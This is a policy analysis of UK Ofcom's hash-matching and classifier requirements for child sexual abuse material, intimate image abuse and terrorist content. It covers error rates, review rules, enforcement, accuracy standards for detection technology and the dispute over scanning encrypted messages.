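Two rates describe its errors. Recall is the share of abuse images that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures that it flags, and because nearly all uploads are harmless, even a low rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a service receives ten million pictures, of which 100 are new abuse images, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare kind of content:

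| | Abuse images | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 |

The reviewers would see about 111 harmless pictures for every abuse image. A developer could truthfully advertise this classifier as more than 99.8% accurate.

Hash matching can produce as many false alarms as a classifier. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a list the size of IWF's would match about 0.3% of harmless uploads, three times the classifier's rate in this example.

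The larger difference is in the consequences of each mistake. A chance hash match usually involves a picture with a similar arrangement of light and dark, and a reviewer can dismiss it at a glance. A classifier's mistakes mostly involve pictures that resemble abuse, such as a child in the bath, a photograph that a parent took for a doctor, or an intimate picture of an adult who looks young. A reviewer then has to judge age and context from a stranger's private picture, without an earlier reviewer's decision to rely on. If the reviewer gets it wrong, a parent may lose an account or face a police inquiry over a legal photograph.

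The legal restrictions that prevent outsiders from testing hash lists on real material also usually prevent them from checking how often this happens. A classifier's performance can also change when offenders adopt a new image generator whose output differs from the classifier's training images, so an old measurement of recall may be too high.

### The May decision on intimate images

On 18 May 2026, Ofcom decided to add hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice, which set out how services can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act. The codes already included perceptual hash matching for CSAM. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) says that intimate image abuse seems to be growing and that generative AI tools are adding to it. Ofcom had proposed the measure in June 2025 as part of a larger package, then moved it ahead of the rest.

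Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) contains the full text. It covers services where users can generate, upload or share pictures or videos and where the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if the service also meets one of these conditions:

- its main purpose is pornography
- it has more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- it stores or shares files

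The measure covers large services even at medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) adds a parallel measure for large general search engines.

A service covered by the measure should use perceptual hashing to compare publicly shared pictures and videos with a hash list. It may use cryptographic hashing only for videos, and only if its list doesn't support perceptual matching for them. That exception suits StopNCII, which hashes videos with MD5, but re-encoding a video can then be enough to escape detection.

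The service should check everything it already hosts within a reasonable time. It should check new uploads before UK users can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. Ofcom wants services to use a list at least as good as StopNCII's.

A service can use a method other than perceptual hash matching if it can show that the method works as well. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026), the minister who presented the amendment to Parliament on 1 June spoke of perceptual hash matching or "demonstrably equivalent tools". This could allow a neural fingerprint that recognises more altered copies, but a service would need a list of such fingerprints, and StopNCII's users would have to hash their pictures again to provide one.

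### Accuracy and review under the code

Under the code, each service should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of listed copies that the system matches. The code doesn't prescribe a hash function or a match threshold.

Suppose 1,000 copies of listed images reach a service. A loose threshold might flag 900 of them along with 9,000 unrelated pictures, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%. A strict one might flag 700 along with 70 unrelated pictures, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 91%. Either could be appropriate under the code, depending on how serious the risk is and how well the service can filter out false matches.

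In setting the balance, a service should consider:

- its own risk, including any available information about how common intimate image abuse is on the service
- the proportion of its matches that are false
- how well its systems identify false matches

A service has to keep a written record of the decision and review it at least every six months. The rules don't require it to measure its miss rate, so it will usually know its precision, which it can estimate by checking a sample of its matches, much better than its recall. Complaints about wrongly removed pictures will also push it towards a stricter threshold, with no equally steady pressure towards a looser one.

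The code treats unverified hashes more cautiously than verified ones. A hash is "verified" if someone determined, when it was added to the list, that the image was intimate image abuse. StopNCII's hashes are generally unverified because no one but the person submitting the hash sees the image first. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the service must treat the upload as suspect and review it. If the service changes the settings of its matching software, the next match with that hash counts as a first match again.

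After that, the service may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the system. This works well when the first match was a real copy. If the first match was a harmless lookalike, the hash is still unconfirmed, but the code no longer specifically requires the service to review the next match. A careful service would keep reviewing matches until it found a real one. The code also requires human review of an "appropriate proportion" of all matches, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

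Ofcom's guidance helps a service choose what proportion of matches people should review. More review is appropriate when the service has set its software to favour recall, when it uses unverified hashes, or when a mistake could make a user lose income or access to an account. Less may be appropriate when confidence is high and waiting for a reviewer would leave an intimate picture online for longer.

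Under the code, if a reviewer finds that a perceptual match is a harmless picture, the service can conclude that the listed image was harmless too only if it reasonably believes the two hashes are identical. This protects victims from having an entry removed from the list because of a lookalike. It also makes it harder for someone to get an entry removed by uploading a forged match, though not impossible, since different images can occasionally share a perceptual hash.

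When a service finds an abusive intimate image that isn't on any hash list it uses, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. This is how the code deals with edited copies that don't match, with each one added after someone discovers it. This can keep up with a few altered versions of a picture, but not with a tool that makes a different version for every upload.

### Enforcement since September

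Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September 2026, before the measure took effect on 30 September. It focuses on pornography and instant messaging services, which Ofcom considers particularly likely to spread intimate images.

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), updated on 26 October, reports that Ofcom has been in contact with 25 high-risk services. Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. Ofcom also opened investigations into the providers of two pornography services, which it chose not to name.

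Blocking British visitors reduces how many people in the UK see a picture, but doesn't remove it. The person shown may have friends, relatives or an employer abroad who can still see it. Ofcom's earlier work on CSAM also led some services to adopt perceptual hashing and others to withdraw from the UK.

Enforcement can also push material from one service to another. In the CSAM programme, two file-sharing services under investigation began redirecting users to a third, Pixeldrain. After Ofcom contacted Pixeldrain's provider, the service also introduced perceptual hash matching, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. None of these cases shows how many copies the new systems catch.

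Survivors have criticised the intimate image measure for leaving too much work to them. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one woman describes others who feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Ofcom replies that a victim will need to report a picture only once, because its hash can then block copies on many services.

That is an improvement for someone who has the picture, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A person can't hash a fabricated image she has never seen. She also has to find and report any copy edited so much that it no longer matches, so "once" applies only to copies that stay close to the original.

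Another change in the law requires services to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on reflecting this in its codes. The deadline doesn't depend on a hash match, so it also helps with edited copies once someone reports them.

### The measures of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, the government and Ofcom announced further measures that extend hash matching for CSAM to pornography sites and introduce it for terrorist content (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites*, 2026). Under these measures, services should also ban users who share CSAM and stop them from returning.

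According to the press release, the terrorism measure will apply to "all other platforms". Its actual scope may be narrower, since Ofcom's codes often limit a measure to services of a certain size or level of risk, as they do for the intimate image measure.

The November measures went to Parliament on the day of the announcement. The intimate image amendments reached Parliament on 1 June and took effect four months later, after a 40-day period in which either House could have rejected them. If the November measures follow the same procedure, they can't take effect before January 2027.

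A match on terrorist content needs more care than a match on CSAM. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal almost regardless of who posts it, but a propaganda picture may also appear in a news report or a historian's article. A perceptual hash matches the picture there too, and it carries no information about why someone posted it.

The duty to ban users makes false matches more harmful, because losing an account can cut a person off from contacts, photographs or income, whereas losing one upload is a nuisance. According to the press release, matching lets a service remove material "without anyone having to see it first". Before banning a user, though, a service would need either a person to confirm the match or a threshold so strict that false matches almost never happened.

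In the same release, Hannah Swirsky, IWF's head of policy, welcomes the measures and says services will also have to take steps against previously unseen CSAM and act on available information about illegal sharing in end-to-end encrypted services. The release doesn't name a technology for finding unseen material. Classifiers are the obvious candidate, but they would raise more false alarms than hash matching. If Ofcom lets services rely mainly on user reports and human moderators instead, there would be fewer false alarms, but more abuse images would stay up.

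### Technology that Ofcom could impose

Ofcom has a separate, stronger power under the Online Safety Act to issue a Technology Notice, which orders a particular service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. A notice can cover only public content when it concerns terrorism, but can also cover private messages when it concerns child sexual abuse.

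Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the provider and consider its response, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. When requiring a specific technology, it must also consider the effects on privacy and freedom of expression. Ofcom (2026) sets out these safeguards in its annual report on this power, published in February.

The power could not be used until the government had set minimum standards of accuracy, which it published on 4 September 2026 in the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom had set out its advice in May, in Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026). That draft relies on an audit. Developers submit evidence in answer to a set of questions, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust, 1 if it has notable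 limitations and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The score for each objective is

100 × points awarded / (5 × number of questions).

A technology must score at least 80 on its performance measurements, which must include the false positive rate, and at least 40 on every other objective. One of those objectives covers deliberate attacks, including evasion. If that objective had five questions, a developer could pass it with robust answers to two and no evidence for the other three. A developer with weak evidence for all five would score 20 and fail.

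The draft groups the objectives under technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, and requires a score of at least 60 in each group. It also requires an overall score of at least 60, with the groups weighted 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The overall requirement is redundant, because if all four scores are at least 60, their weighted average must be too.

The scores measure the evidence for a technology, not its error rates. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum recall. A single limit would be hard to justify for tools as different as hash matching and a classifier, and a tolerable rate depends on how many pictures a service handles. But without such limits, the public cannot infer from accreditation how often a tool misses edited copies or flags innocent users.

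Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Such tests could have used confirmed abuse images under controlled conditions, which outside researchers can't do. An audit is cheaper and covers matters a single test would omit, such as maintenance and security, but it depends heavily on what developers choose to measure.

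### The dispute over private messages

Hash matching on public posts is relatively uncontroversial, since the service can already see them. Most of the dispute concerns end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read. The company carrying such a message can't compute a hash of a picture in it, so software on the sender's device would have to check the picture against a list before encrypting it.

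Ofcom's consultation on Technology Notices received more than 800 responses, 782 of them from a campaign for end-to-end encryption by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. That number reflects how well the campaign mobilised people rather than public opinion, so the case against scanning has to rest on its arguments.

One argument against checking every picture before it is sent is that this treats all users as suspects and defeats the purpose of encryption, even if the message itself stays encrypted. Another is that a government could press a company to add political images to the list, because the software looks for whatever hashes it receives and outsiders can't easily audit them. Apple withdrew its scanning plan after strong criticism over privacy, even though the plan included safeguards.

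Child-protection groups reply that the check can be very limited. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for preventing uploads and presents this as compatible with privacy. A device that only compares hashes doesn't need to tell anyone about pictures that don't match. If it blocks matches without reporting them, an innocent user whose picture is matched by mistake loses only that picture from the conversation. The people in abuse images also have a claim to privacy, and every new copy violates it.

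The reply is strongest for known material with a strict threshold, but even then accuracy matters because of the scale. If an app checks a billion pictures a day against a list of 3.2 million entries, the formula from the first section gives 3.2 million false matches a day at a false-match probability of one in a billion per comparison. At one in a trillion, it gives 3,200. That might be tolerable if the software only blocks pictures, but reaching it would mean missing more edited copies.

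A limited check doesn't resolve the objection about control, because the same software would work with any list. Independent audits and a requirement that several organisations in different countries approve each entry could make misuse harder. Users would still have to trust those organisations, and trust later governments not to interfere with the arrangement.

Classifiers would intensify the dispute because they would have to score every private picture, including legal intimate ones, and would make most of their mistakes on the pictures people most want to keep private. A user could reasonably accept comparison with a list of confirmed abuse images but reject this. But hash matching alone would miss most new synthetic images and many edited ones, so pressure to add classifiers will probably grow as generative tools spread.

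In the European Union, even voluntary scanning has become legally uncertain. A temporary exemption from the ePrivacy rules, which protect the confidentiality of communications, had allowed messaging services to look for CSAM, but it has lapsed. IWF is campaigning for the EU to restore it, citing its latest figures on AI-generated images. Those figures show a growing problem, but hash matching is least able to find wholly new images. The figures therefore support restoring hash matching mainly to the extent that people recirculate AI-generated images after analysts have added them to hash lists.
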